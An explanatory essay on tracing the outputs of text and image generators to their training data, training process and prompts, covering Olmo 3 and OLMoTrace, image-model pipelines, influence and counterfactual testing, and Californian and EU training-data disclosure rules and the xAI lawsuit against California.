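# Explaining text and image generators from their training data, training process and prompts

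## How text and image generators are made, and what it means to explain them

A text generator, such as the model behind ChatGPT, writes a reply to a written request. An image generator turns a written description into a picture. Both are neural networks, which consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and code that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by adjusting them little by little over an enormous collection of examples, so reading the code rarely explains why a model produced a particular sentence or picture.

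Researchers can explain a text or image generator by examining the numbers inside its network and the signals that pass between them. They can also give an input-side explanation, which points to the training data, the training choices or the prompt (the text that a user or operator supplies). *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (Schneider, 2024) surveys both approaches and names four sources that an explanation method can draw on: data, model, optimisation (the training procedure and its objective) and prompt. Developers can modify each of the four to make a model easier to explain.

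That list is still a good starting point, though the survey's details are out of date. When Schneider wrote it, commercial vendors often withheld even a coarse summary of their training data, and researchers had few ways to connect that data to a given output. Both have changed since. However, the systematic review *Explainable Generative AI* (2026), which covers 63 articles, found fragmented approaches and no standard way to evaluate an explanation.

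The ten cases are in pipeline order. The first four are public summaries of training data, a search tool for a training corpus, influence functions, and the tracing of generated images. The next three are a language model with concepts built in, a verbal tic that came from a reward, and traits that pass through number sequences. The last three are edits to text prompts, the link between prompt words and parts of a picture, and models' explanations of themselves.

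### From raw data to an output

Olmo 3, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because Ai2 published the data and intermediate versions for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a pool of 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Ai2 removed duplicates, then deliberately repeated some of the better documents, and trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of the resulting mix.

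An image generator needs training pictures with text attached. The example here is Qwen-Image-2.0, from Alibaba's Qwen team. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) says the team ran eight filters before the first training stage to discard corrupted files, duplicates, inappropriate content and pictures that did not match their captions, among other things. Another model often writes the captions. *Lens* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 captioned all 800 million training images for Lens, Microsoft's image generator, at an average of 109 words each.

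In pretraining, the first and largest training stage, a language model is trained only to predict the next token. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* uses the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a loss, a number that measures how bad the prediction was. This is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats the process with more text. Early predictions are close to random, but after enough text the model gives "right", "around" and "back" high probabilities. To write a reply, the model picks one token, adds it to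 the text and predicts again.

OpenAI states on the same page that its models keep no copies of their training text, and that it removes duplicates to reduce the risk of the models repeating training data. These statements are compatible only if "keeping a copy" means something narrower than being able to reproduce a passage.

Most image generators learn by denoising. *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), on the predecessor of the model followed here, sets out the arithmetic. Take a training picture in compressed form, x₀, and a field of pure random noise, x₁. Blend them:

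x_t = t·x₀ + (1 − t)·x₁

At t = 1 the blend is the clean picture, and at t = 0 it is all noise. The model receives the blend, the value of t and an encoding of the caption, and predicts x₀ − x₁, the direction from the noise to the picture. The loss is the squared error of that prediction. To generate a new picture, the program starts from fresh noise and repeatedly moves a small distance in the predicted direction. Qwen-Image-2.0 takes 40 such steps in its full version and 4 in a faster one. Denoising is also used for text. *SwaFlow* (2026) is a suite of language models that learn across noise levels in a similar way.

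A pretrained model can continue a text or fill in a picture but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training makes it do so more reliably. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning, which Olmo 3 adds next, uses pairs of answers and makes the better one in each pair more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own outputs, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of output more likely.

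These stages do very different amounts of work on different behaviours. On AIME 2025, a competition mathematics test, Ai2's *Model Card for Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct* gives scores of 8.2 after supervised fine-tuning, 23.3 after preference tuning and 57.9 after reinforcement learning. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the same three versions scored 87.7, 87.3 and 88.8. So anyone asking why this model solves hard mathematics problems has good reason to look at the later stages, and anyone asking why it follows instructions should look at fine-tuning or earlier. (The mathematics scores don't prove that reinforcement learning taught the mathematics. It may have drawn out something that earlier training had put there.)

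The Qwen team pretrained Qwen-Image-2.0 for 700,000 steps on small pictures and another 250,000 on larger ones, then used supervised fine-tuning on hand-picked images for only about 10,000 steps. The team then applied reinforcement learning with separate reward models for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt and portraits. The portrait model gives higher scores to images with plausible anatomy and realistic skin.

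The remaining inputs arrive when someone uses the model. A system prompt, which the developer or operator writes, comes before the user's message. The default in Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO* is the single sentence "You are a helpful AI assistant." For public demos of an earlier model, Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B Instruct* gives a system prompt that states the model's name and maker. If a user of that demo asks the model its name, a correct answer could come entirely from the system prompt, which the user may never see, rather than from training data about OLMo 2.

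Image systems often rewrite the user's request. Qwen-Image-2.0 has a "prompt enhancer", a separate language model that turns a short request into a detailed one. Its developers took detailed captions, removed lighting, texture or layout until they read like casual requests, and trained the model to put the detail back. Lens also rewrites requests, using GPT-5.5 by default. If a user asks for a castle and gets a castle above a sea of clouds, the clouds may come from the rewriter, and searching the image model's training pictures would not reveal that.

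The last step is sampling, in which a program randomly draws one token using the probabilities a language model produces. For Olmo 3, Ai2 recommends a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens more likely, and a "top-p" of 0.95, which limits the draw to the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to 95%. An image generator gets its randomness mainly from the starting noise.

### Documenting, tracing and changing

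An explainability lever is anything in this pipeline that someone can record, search, change or build in to help explain outputs. People use levers for three purposes, and treating success at one as success at another causes a lot of confusion.

A developer can document an input, for example by publishing a list of data sources. *Explainable Generative AI* would call this transparency and distinguish it from explainability, which requires reasons for a particular output. The distinction seems right, because knowing that a model learned from academic PDFs does not explain why it wrote a given sentence.

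A researcher can also trace an output back to a training document, a reward or a word in the prompt. Most people mean this when they ask for an explanation, and it is much harder.

Finally, a developer can change an input to make the resulting model easier to explain. Schneider's examples include training a model to cite evidence for its claims, and restricting it to a few supplied documents when it answers, so that a reader has only those documents to check. Schneider also points out that the training data limits the explanations a model can give, since a model whose data never contained "because" or "due to" would never produce an explanation with those words.

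### Resemblance is not influence

A passage in the training data can match a model's output word for word without having made a difference to it. Suppose a model writes "Water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level", and a search of its training text finds a school website with exactly those words. If a thousand other pages state the same fact, a model trained without the school's page would almost certainly write the same sentence.

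Influence is the difference that a training example makes: how much an output would change if training had left the example out. For a model trained on a dataset D, one way to write the influence of an example z on an output y is

log p(y | D) − log p(y | D without z)

where p is the probability that the trained model gives to y. For the school website this is close to zero. It is close to zero for each of the other thousand pages too, although together they are presumably the reason the model knows the boiling point of water. Influence therefore depends on what the comparison removes, and a statement that "this document had no influence" is compatible with the whole group having had a great deal.

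Training examples can also shape an output without resembling it. For example, fine-tuning answers about cooking might have taught the model to reply in one short sentence, even if none of them mentions boiling points. A search for shared words would miss those answers.

### Faithfulness and the counterfactual test

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually produced the output. Schneider lists faithfulness separately from plausibility, which is whether the audience finds the explanation understandable and convincing. In one of Schneider's invented examples, the snow in a generated mountain picture is explained as the result of the word "bright" in the prompt. This explanation is plausible enough, but it is faithful only if the word did lead to the snow.

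A counterfactual test checks a supposed cause by removing it, running the model again (or retraining it) and seeing whether the output changes. This is easy for the snow, where a researcher can delete "bright" from the prompt, generate a batch of pictures and count how many have snow. Testing the effect of training data can be very expensive. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that making Olmo 3 Think 32B took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 processors, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per processor-hour. Most of that time went on pretraining, and an exact test of one pretraining document would mean repeating pretraining without that document.

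Researchers therefore either estimate the result with influence functions or run a smaller experiment. Ettinger and colleagues ran many small experiments, which they call microanneals. In a typical case, they continued training a model on 10 billion tokens, about half from a candidate dataset and the rest from the web, and compared it with a model that got 10 billion tokens of web text only. This is a real counterfactual test because both models get the same amount of training. A dataset of multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions raised the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, by 3 points in this comparison.

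Some of the more striking results from the same work are weaker evidence. After extra training that included one mathematics dataset, the model scored 38.2 points higher on GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, than it had before that training. Some of the gain could come from the additional training itself or from the web text in the mix. It would be surprising if these accounted for most of the gain, but the comparison can't rule that out.

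*Lens* describes a cleaner test for images, in which the Microsoft team trained three small models of identical design on the same 130 million pictures and varied only the captions, which were brief, detailed, or an even mix of the two. The model trained on detailed captions did best on GenEval, which checks whether a picture contains the objects, counts and colours specified in the prompt. In another experiment, the team removed all text-related prompts from the reinforcement learning stage, and the average score on a test of rendering words in pictures fell from 0.869 to 0.832.

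All of these experiments measure how a whole dataset affects an average score. They don't identify which document produced which sentence, and applying the results of the small runs to a full-size model requires assuming that they hold at that scale.

The Qwen team's practice shows how easily engineers can assign a cause to a fault before testing whether it is the right one. Its "data flywheel" collects failed pictures and automatically sorts them by cause: missing training data, insufficient reinforcement learning or a poor prompt. These categories are close to Schneider's list, but leave out the model's design. To diagnose missing data, the system searches for similar training examples and checks whether they are scarce, so the diagnosis rests on resemblance. The team then combines the fixes for all three causes in the next round of training. If a fault disappears, that may be all an engineer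 needs, but nobody can tell from that round alone which fix removed it.

### One output or a tendency

Because of sampling, the same prompt can produce "she turned right" on one run and "she turned around" on the next. *Explainable Generative AI* concludes that an explanation should account for the range of outputs a model could plausibly produce, rather than a single one. This goes a little too far, because someone accused of a crime by a chatbot wants to know why it gave that answer. A researcher with access to the random seed can study a single output by holding the randomness fixed, changing one input and seeing how that output changes.

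But the two questions need different evidence. If a model completes the sentence with "right" 80% of the time and "around" 15% of the time, the training data may explain those percentages, but whether the model writes "around" on a particular run is partly luck. A claim about a tendency needs many runs with the supposed cause and many without it, because any single output might have changed anyway.

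### Who can run which test

Schneider distinguishes black-box access, where a researcher sees only outputs, from white-box access to the model, its training data and its training procedure, with a wide grey area between them. For input-side explanation, the grey area matters most, because researchers often have access to a model's weights or its training data but not both.

Someone with only a chat window can edit prompts and count the results, but usually can't see the system prompt or any rewriting of their own prompt. Someone who has the weights can also see exact probabilities, fix the random seed and train the model further. Neither can search the training data for a source, or retrain the model without that source, unless they also have the data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of 41 selected language model releases, classifies 27 as open-weight and only 14 as open-source or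 reproducible, meaning that outsiders also get substantial access to the training code and to the data or information about it.

Saved intermediate versions of a model also help researchers explain its behaviour. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) accompanies a model with a saved version from every major training stage, so researchers can check at which stage a behaviour first appears. The *SwaFlow* release includes 386 saved training states and the order of the training data, so researchers can regenerate the text used in any training step. Few commercial models come with such records, and their users depend on what the developer chooses or is legally required to publish about the data and training.

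## Public summaries of training data under Californian and European law

A written description is the simplest tool for understanding training data. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The dataset's creators would explain why they made it, what it contains, how they collected and cleaned it, and what others should and shouldn't use it for. Datasheets were voluntary, and each covered one dataset. California and the European Union now require developers to describe everything they trained a model on, but in far less detail.

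### What the two laws require

California's AB 2013, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022 that Californians can use, free or paid. The developer must post documentation about the training data online, and again before each substantial modification. According to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm alert, "developer" seems to include companies that modify someone else's model, not only the large laboratories. The law exempts systems whose sole purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems that only federal bodies can use.

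The documentation must contain a "high-level summary" of the datasets, with twelve kinds of information:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
3. the number of data points, for which a range will do
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
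7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information (facts about groups of consumers, not individuals)
9. any cleaning or other processing, and its purpose
10. the period of collection
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that a model generated

AB 2013 doesn't define "high-level". Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) adds that the law has no compliance mechanism and no provisions on trade secrets. A developer that writes "trillions of tokens" therefore can't be sure whether it has complied.

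The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training data. The European Commission supplies the form in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which is meant as a "common minimal baseline". The template has tick boxes for the amount of each kind of data, fields for each type of source, and a section on processing. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that providers must also list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, by amount of data.

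Open Future, a group that had proposed a stricter form, objects in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission accepted broad ranges instead of precise figures. The objection has some force, since the highest range for text, "more than 10 trillion tokens", covers both a model trained on 11 trillion tokens and one trained on 100 trillion.

Models on the European market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Maynard, who compared early filings. The duty already applied to newer models, but the Commission couldn't enforce it until 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for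 information* that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), by TIC's en la Web, reports more than thirty recipients. Requests about copyright and transparency went especially to companies that had published no summary or had stayed out of voluntary talks.

In March 2026 Tech Policy Press published a complaint that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not released any summaries. Five months later the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, reported in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that it had found 39 summaries from all providers and thought another 20 were missing. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80 summaries found and 46 missing. The prospect of fines probably explains much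 of the increase in published summaries, though both counts also rise when companies release new models.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Midjourney disclose

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* consists of five short paragraphs. It lists the sources as publicly available data, data from third parties, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but names no dataset. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" of text, images, audio and video. OpenAI says it takes steps to reduce personal information in the data and uses "a variety of techniques" to process it.

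Midjourney, which makes a popular image generator, lists similar categories in its *AB2013 Documentation* (2026) and gives the size of its training data as "billions of images, text, and audiovisual content". It is more direct about copyright, stating that it uses some data that may be under copyright and relies on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put its training data at "billions of tokens" of text, images and multimedia. Johnston argued in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that this was too low by a factor of ten thousand to a million. In its European filing for Claude Opus 5, *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), Anthropic ticked "more than 10 trillion", which supports at least Johnston's claim that the "billions" figure was too low.

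Developers disclose more in the European form in other respects too. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) is seven pages long, and Midjourney's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) uses the same headings.

| Provider and model | Sources | Size | Filtering | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages); unnamed public and private datasets; its own crawler, GPTBot; users' conversations; work by hired professionals | Over 10 trillion text tokens, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video | Quality, duplicates, safety, personal information, illegal content, known piracy sites | From GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed internal and third-party models |
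| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl; datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face; licensed and other private data; its own crawler, ClaudeBot; users' conversations; "acquired physical texts" | Over 10 trillion text tokens and 1 billion images | "Active filtering, scoring, moderation, and blocking" of illegal content | From unnamed speech-to-text, language and vision-language models, some of them Anthropic's own unreleased models |
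| Midjourney, image and video models | Unnamed public, licensed and purchased datasets; unnamed crawlers; users' prompts and other data | Under 1 billion text tokens, over 1 billion images and 1 million hours of video | Duplicates, low quality, safety, sensitive personal information | Midjourney "may use internal models" |

Some entries are hard to interpret. OpenAI gives the period of its crawling as about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015, and it gives about 2018 as the start of data collection in its Californian disclosure. The earliest pages presumably come from someone else's archive. Midjourney reports more than a billion images and less than a billion tokens of text, which it describes as annotations and captions. If every image had a caption, the average caption would be shorter than one token. Perhaps most of the images have no caption, or the company counted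 the captions elsewhere or ticked the wrong box.

Providers have also avoided giving the information requested in particular fields. In the field for the most relevant domain names, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "academic, research, patent, and other technical repositories". The AI Accountability Lab found in August that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Where the form requires the crawler's name, Midjourney wrote that "deals are bound by confidentiality obligations".

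The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. For transparency, GPT-6 Astra has a C+, Claude Opus 5 a C, and Midjourney's models a D. All of them have a D+ for usefulness. Two small language models from the French company Pleias have an A+ on both measures, and the image generator Bria 3.2 has a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness.

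Stanford researchers score developers on what they make public in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. In December 2025, they found that the composition of training data was still among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) cites this finding as evidence that the mandates don't work. But the index came out before the first Californian deadline and eight months before the EU could fine anyone, so it is better read as a baseline for measuring the laws' effects.

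### Looking for the source of a false claim

Suppose GPT-6 Astra tells a user that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, an old and widespread myth, and the user wants to know why it said so. OpenAI's European summary lists Common Crawl as part of the training text, and Common Crawl almost certainly contains the myth, along with many pages that debunk it. But Common Crawl is released in dated versions and OpenAI doesn't say which it used, so the user can't check which pages were available. The user also can't tell which pages survived the filters, because OpenAI doesn't give its filtering rules.

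The synthetic data is a more interesting lead, because GPT-6 Astra learned partly from the output of GPT-5.6, and the user could ask GPT-5.6 the same question. If GPT-5.6 repeated the myth, that still wouldn't show that GPT-6 Astra learned it from GPT-5.6, since both models may have picked it up from the same web pages. The myth could also have come from a ChatGPT conversation in the training data. Or the wording of the user's question may have prompted the answer, and no description of the training data would reveal that.

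Summaries are somewhat more useful for ruling sources out. OpenAI gives 6 August 2026 as its latest collection date, so a rumour that began two weeks later is probably not in the original training data. This is not certain, because OpenAI says only that "some data" dates from no later than that day. Anthropic marks audio and video as "not applicable" for Claude Opus 5, which seems to exclude a claim made only in a video. But Anthropic also lists speech-to-text models among its sources of synthetic data, so a transcript of the video could still be in the training data.

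Users learn less from these summaries about images than about text. If Midjourney draws a Viking in a horned helmet, which is another myth, the user can learn from the summary only that the company trained on "visual art works" and "illustrations", which doesn't narrow down the possible explanations for the horns.

Better summaries would make it easier to find the possible sources of an output, but they wouldn't show which sources influenced it. Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing the Data Trail* that a model's parameters don't link back to its training data by default. Someone with a complete list of pages could find every mention of the Great Wall and would still have to show that those pages affected the output. Few people can try this, because only a handful of developers publish the full text of their training data.

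### xAI's case against California

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025 to block the state's law on disclosing generative AI training data. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* lists three constitutional claims. xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, which are property, without compensation, that it compels the company to speak in violation of the First Amendment, and that it is too vague to satisfy due process. xAI says the law "hands competitors a roadmap" to how the company builds its models.

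The worry about competitors is reasonable. Ai2 needed many small training runs to find which datasets improved Olmo 3, and a developer that could read such results on a competitor's website would save that expense. Goodwin describes the choice and processing of data as a developer's "secret recipe".

California told the appeal court that the law serves "an important governmental interest" in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The law firm Perkins Coie quotes a more specific aim of the bill, to help people compare competing systems and compensate for their shortcomings. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, supports California and argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate and useful information about commercial products.

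A federal judge refused on 5 March 2026 to suspend the law while xAI's case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the order's criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals". To win on trade secrets, xAI had to show that the law would make it reveal actual trade secrets, and PPC Land reports that the court found its argument too abstract. The judge did accept that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement, because California had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. The ruling concerned xAI's chances of winning, and the constitutional questions remain open. xAI argued its appeal before the Ninth Circuit on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026).

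Much of the dispute depends on how detailed a "high-level summary" has to be. If OpenAI's five paragraphs are enough, rivals learn almost nothing from them, and the trade-secret claim looks weak. California's case also looks weak, because nobody could use those paragraphs to choose between two chatbots. Both sides have a stronger argument if the law requires named datasets and actual quantities.

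### Reasons, contents and rights

Orr thinks accountability depends on knowing why a developer included some data and left other data out, and that even a longer list of contents would hide those decisions. Crawlers are Orr's best example. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't reveal how their crawlers discover pages or decide which to collect first, and earlier research suggests that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language institutional sites. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes a series of improvised choices seem orderly and closed to challenge.

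This criticism fits what developers have published better than it fits the Californian law, which requires them to explain how the data serves the system's purpose and why they processed it. OpenAI answered that data helps its systems "better understand human language and the world". Better enforcement might produce better answers, but a developer's reasons for using data don't explain an output any more than a list of the data does. For example, OpenAI might have had an excellent reason to include a site that contains the Great Wall myth, but that reason wouldn't explain why a model repeated the myth.

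Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) write in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* that the EU duty is meant to let people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. An illustrator who wants to know whether a company used a particular drawing doesn't need to know what effect the drawing had. In California, a summary may give that illustrator a dataset and a collection period to check, as Popular AI notes, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. An OpenAI lawyer argued against going further, telling Californian legislators that they shouldn't make developers disclose to copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Wu (2025) in *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus*.

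Even a thin summary can be useful. Because OpenAI and Anthropic name their crawlers, a website owner can list GPTBot and ClaudeBot in robots.txt, the file for marking pages that crawlers should not visit, and then check the server's logs to see whether they complied. The owner can't do this for Midjourney's crawlers without knowing their names. Auditors can also hold a company to a published figure and compare it with other evidence. Anthropic's two disclosures, for example, give figures that don't match, "billions" and "more than 10 trillion", and the AI Office can now demand the documents behind the second.

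## OLMoTrace: searching the full training text for a model's own words

Ai2 publishes all the text it uses to train its Olmo models. Researchers can therefore search that text for an exact sentence, count how often it occurs, see which training stage it belongs to and read the page around it. They can also show that a sentence never occurs, which no outsider can do for GPT-6 Astra. With enough computing power, they could retrain the model without certain pages.

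The difficulty is searching so much text quickly. In April 2025 Ai2 released OLMoTrace, a tool that highlights parts of a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data, and lists documents that contain them. It runs after the model has finished writing, so it has no effect on the reply. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, give these figures for the data it searches for one model, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct:

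| Training stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Mid-training, a shorter stage on selected material | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |
| Total | about 3.2 billion | about 4.6 trillion |

At launch the tool covered this model and two smaller ones, OLMo 2 13B Instruct and OLMoE 1B 7B Instruct. In November 2025 Ai2 extended it to Olmo 3, which seems to be the newest family it covers, and in the announcement suggested trying it with the 32B Think model. Any company could build such a tool for its own models, even one that keeps its training data secret, because the search needs access to the data but users only need to see the results.

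### From a reply to a list of documents

OLMoTrace processes a reply in five steps:

1. It finds every maximal match, which is a run of words that appears in the training data and isn't part of a longer run that also does. A match can't continue past the end of a sentence or line, or cut a word in half.
2. It keeps the most distinctive matches. The number it keeps is 5% of the number of tokens in the reply, rounded up.
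3. It retrieves up to 10 documents for each match, choosing 10 at random if there are more.
4. It merges overlapping matches into one highlight, and merges extracts that come from the same document.
5. It ranks the documents by relevance to the prompt and the reply, and colours them accordingly.

The tool measures how distinctive a match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens in the training data. The product, called the match's unigram probability, is low when the match is long, contains rare words, or both. For example, a phrase of five tokens that each make up 1% of the data has a unigram probability of 0.01⁵, or one in ten billion. A phrase of two tokens that each make up a millionth of the data has a probability of one in a trillion, so the tool would select it over the longer phrase. Ai2 first tried keeping the longest matches, but got less relevant documents.

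OLMoTrace keeps about one match for every 20 tokens in a reply and retrieves at most 10 extracts for each match. The average reply in Ai2's tests had 458 tokens, which gives 23 matches and at most 230 extracts. OLMoTrace discards the other matches, so text without a highlight may still appear in the training data.

Merging can mislead users in the opposite direction. A highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data if its first half comes from one document and its second half, with some overlap, from another. Liu (2025) warns users about this in *Going beyond open data*. Ai2 had released only part of the tool's code, so Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) had to write their own version, SimpleTrace, for *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*. It avoids the problem by merging two matches only if the combined passage also occurs in the data.

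For the ranking, OLMoTrace uses BM25, a standard formula in search engines. A document d gets a score for each word w in the query, and the scores are added up:

score(d) = Σ idf(w) · f · (k + 1) / (f + k · (1 − b + b · L / A))

Here f is the number of times w occurs in the document, L is the document's length, A is the average length, and k and b are constants. The factor idf(w) is larger for words that few documents contain. A rare word shared with the query therefore raises a document's score a lot, though each repetition adds less, and the gain is smaller if the document is very long. The query is the user's prompt and the model's reply. BM25 only ranks the documents already matched, so a highly relevant page that shares no distinctive phrase with the reply will never appear in the list.

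### Finding the longest match in one lookup

The first step needs the most computation. OLMoTrace relies on infini-gram, a search engine that stores a sorted list of every ending, or suffix, of the training text. Computer scientists call this list a suffix array. Take a corpus that consists of one sentence, "the ship left port before the storm". It has seven suffixes, one starting at each word, and in alphabetical order they are:

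1. before the storm
2. left port before the storm
3. port before the storm
4. ship left port before the storm
5. storm
6. the ship left port before the storm
7. the storm

Suppose a model writes "the ship left before the storm". The program looks up the whole sentence and doesn't find it, but the search ends where the sentence would belong, between entries 5 and 6. Because the list is alphabetical, the entry that shares the most opening words with the sentence must be next to that place. Entry 5 shares none and entry 6 shares three, so the longest match from the first word is "the ship left". The program doesn't need to look up "the", "the ship" and "the ship left" separately.

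The program runs the same search from every other word in parallel. The search from "ship" finds "ship left", which the program discards because "the ship left" already contains it. The search from "before" finds "before the storm". The two maximal matches are therefore "the ship left" and "before the storm".

A real index works the same way, but stores positions in the text instead of copying out each suffix. Each step of a search halves the remaining list, so searching trillions of entries takes about 40 steps. Each step needs two reads from disk, and Ai2 splits the index into 12 parts, so each token in the reply needs 40 × 2 × 12 = 960 reads. For 458 tokens that is about 440,000 reads, or 5.5 seconds at the disks' maximum of 80,000 reads per second. Liu and colleagues measured a shorter average, 4.46 seconds, for the first three steps of OLMoTrace's process, perhaps because some of the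 data was already in memory. Looking up every possible run of words separately would take about 20 minutes, according to *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data* (2025), an account by the tool's technical lead.

### How relevant the documents are

An exact match can come from a page on a different subject. The same account gives the example of a reply saying that Celine Dion "has been involved in philanthropy". The training data may contain those five words in a page about someone else, and the BM25 ranking is meant to move such pages down the list.

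To check how well this works, Liu and colleagues had a human expert score the top five documents for each of 98 conversations from Ai2's internal use of its models. Scores ran from 0 to 3. For a question about breast cancer symptoms, a page about heart attack symptoms would score 0, a page about cancer in general 1, a page about a side effect of breast cancer treatment 2, and a page about a symptom specific to breast cancer 3. The team then had GPT-4o score the documents on a similar scale and used its scores to improve the tool's settings.

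| Settings | Judge | First document | Top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | Human expert | 1.90 | 1.43 |
| Early | GPT-4o | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Final | GPT-4o | 1.82 | 1.50 |

By GPT-4o's scores the tool improved, especially for the top five. The fall from 1.90 to 1.82 doesn't contradict this, because GPT-4o scored slightly more harshly than the human did. But the team adjusted the settings using the same 98 conversations, and new conversations might well score lower. Even in the final version, the first document scored 2 or 3 only 63% of the time, and otherwise it was off topic or too general. The scores also measure only whether a document is about the right subject, so a document with a perfect score may have made no difference to the reply.

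### What individual matches establish

In one of Ai2's demonstrations, the model writes "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair," and OLMoTrace finds these exact words in at least ten training documents. The matches show that the model could have learned the claim from its training data. The claim is true, but the matches don't prove it, since the myth about seeing the Great Wall from the Moon would probably produce plenty of matches too. Ten documents also don't amount to ten independent sources, because websites copy each other. The link to the original web page is useful because it lets the user judge the source. Liu and colleagues present this as fact checking but caution that the documents are not supporting evidence for the reply, which is consistent only if the user does the checking.

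Another demonstration is a story in the style of Tolkien. Its phrase "I'm going on an adventure" matches a piece of fan fiction about hobbits, so the phrase isn't original. But it's doubtful that the model got it from the fan fiction. Bilbo says the line in the 2012 film of *The Hobbit*, and people have presumably quoted it all over the web. The model could also have put together such an ordinary sentence without having seen it.

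The last demonstration is a problem from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. The model has to work out how many ways there are to choose 4 things from 10, and it writes out the formula and the answer, 210. The entire expression appears in the post-training data. Liu says the model "could have easily learned it through memorization". The match shows that the model didn't need to calculate the answer, but it may still be able to. A researcher could test this by asking for the number of ways to choose 5 things from 37, which is 435,897, after checking that the training data doesn't contain that calculation. The match also covers only one step, and doesn't explain how the model arrived at a step that helps to solve the problem.

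Ai2's most convincing example is an error by its 13B model, which gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023 although its pretraining data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the false date in post-training examples. This match is better evidence of a cause than the others because the date is specific and wrong, so the model would have been unlikely to produce it otherwise. Ai2 then removed text with such dates from the post-training data of its 32B model. That could have served as a counterfactual test, but Liu doesn't report what knowledge cutoff the 32B model gave, and a clean test would have required retraining the 13B model.

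### Reading too much into a highlight

Liu and colleagues say that users shouldn't interpret the retrieved documents as having a causal effect on the reply. They chose exact matching because they assumed that documents that share wording with a reply are likely to have influenced it, but they didn't test that assumption.

Other descriptions are less careful. Ai2's announcement of Olmo 3 promised that users could see "not only what the model is doing, but why". HKUST Library's *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace* recommends the tool to researchers as a way to "verify the origins" of outputs. The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* wrongly reports that users can tell whether a reply comes from memorised knowledge, creative combination or hallucination. Users can't tell this from the tool because a false statement may consist entirely of phrases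 from the training data.

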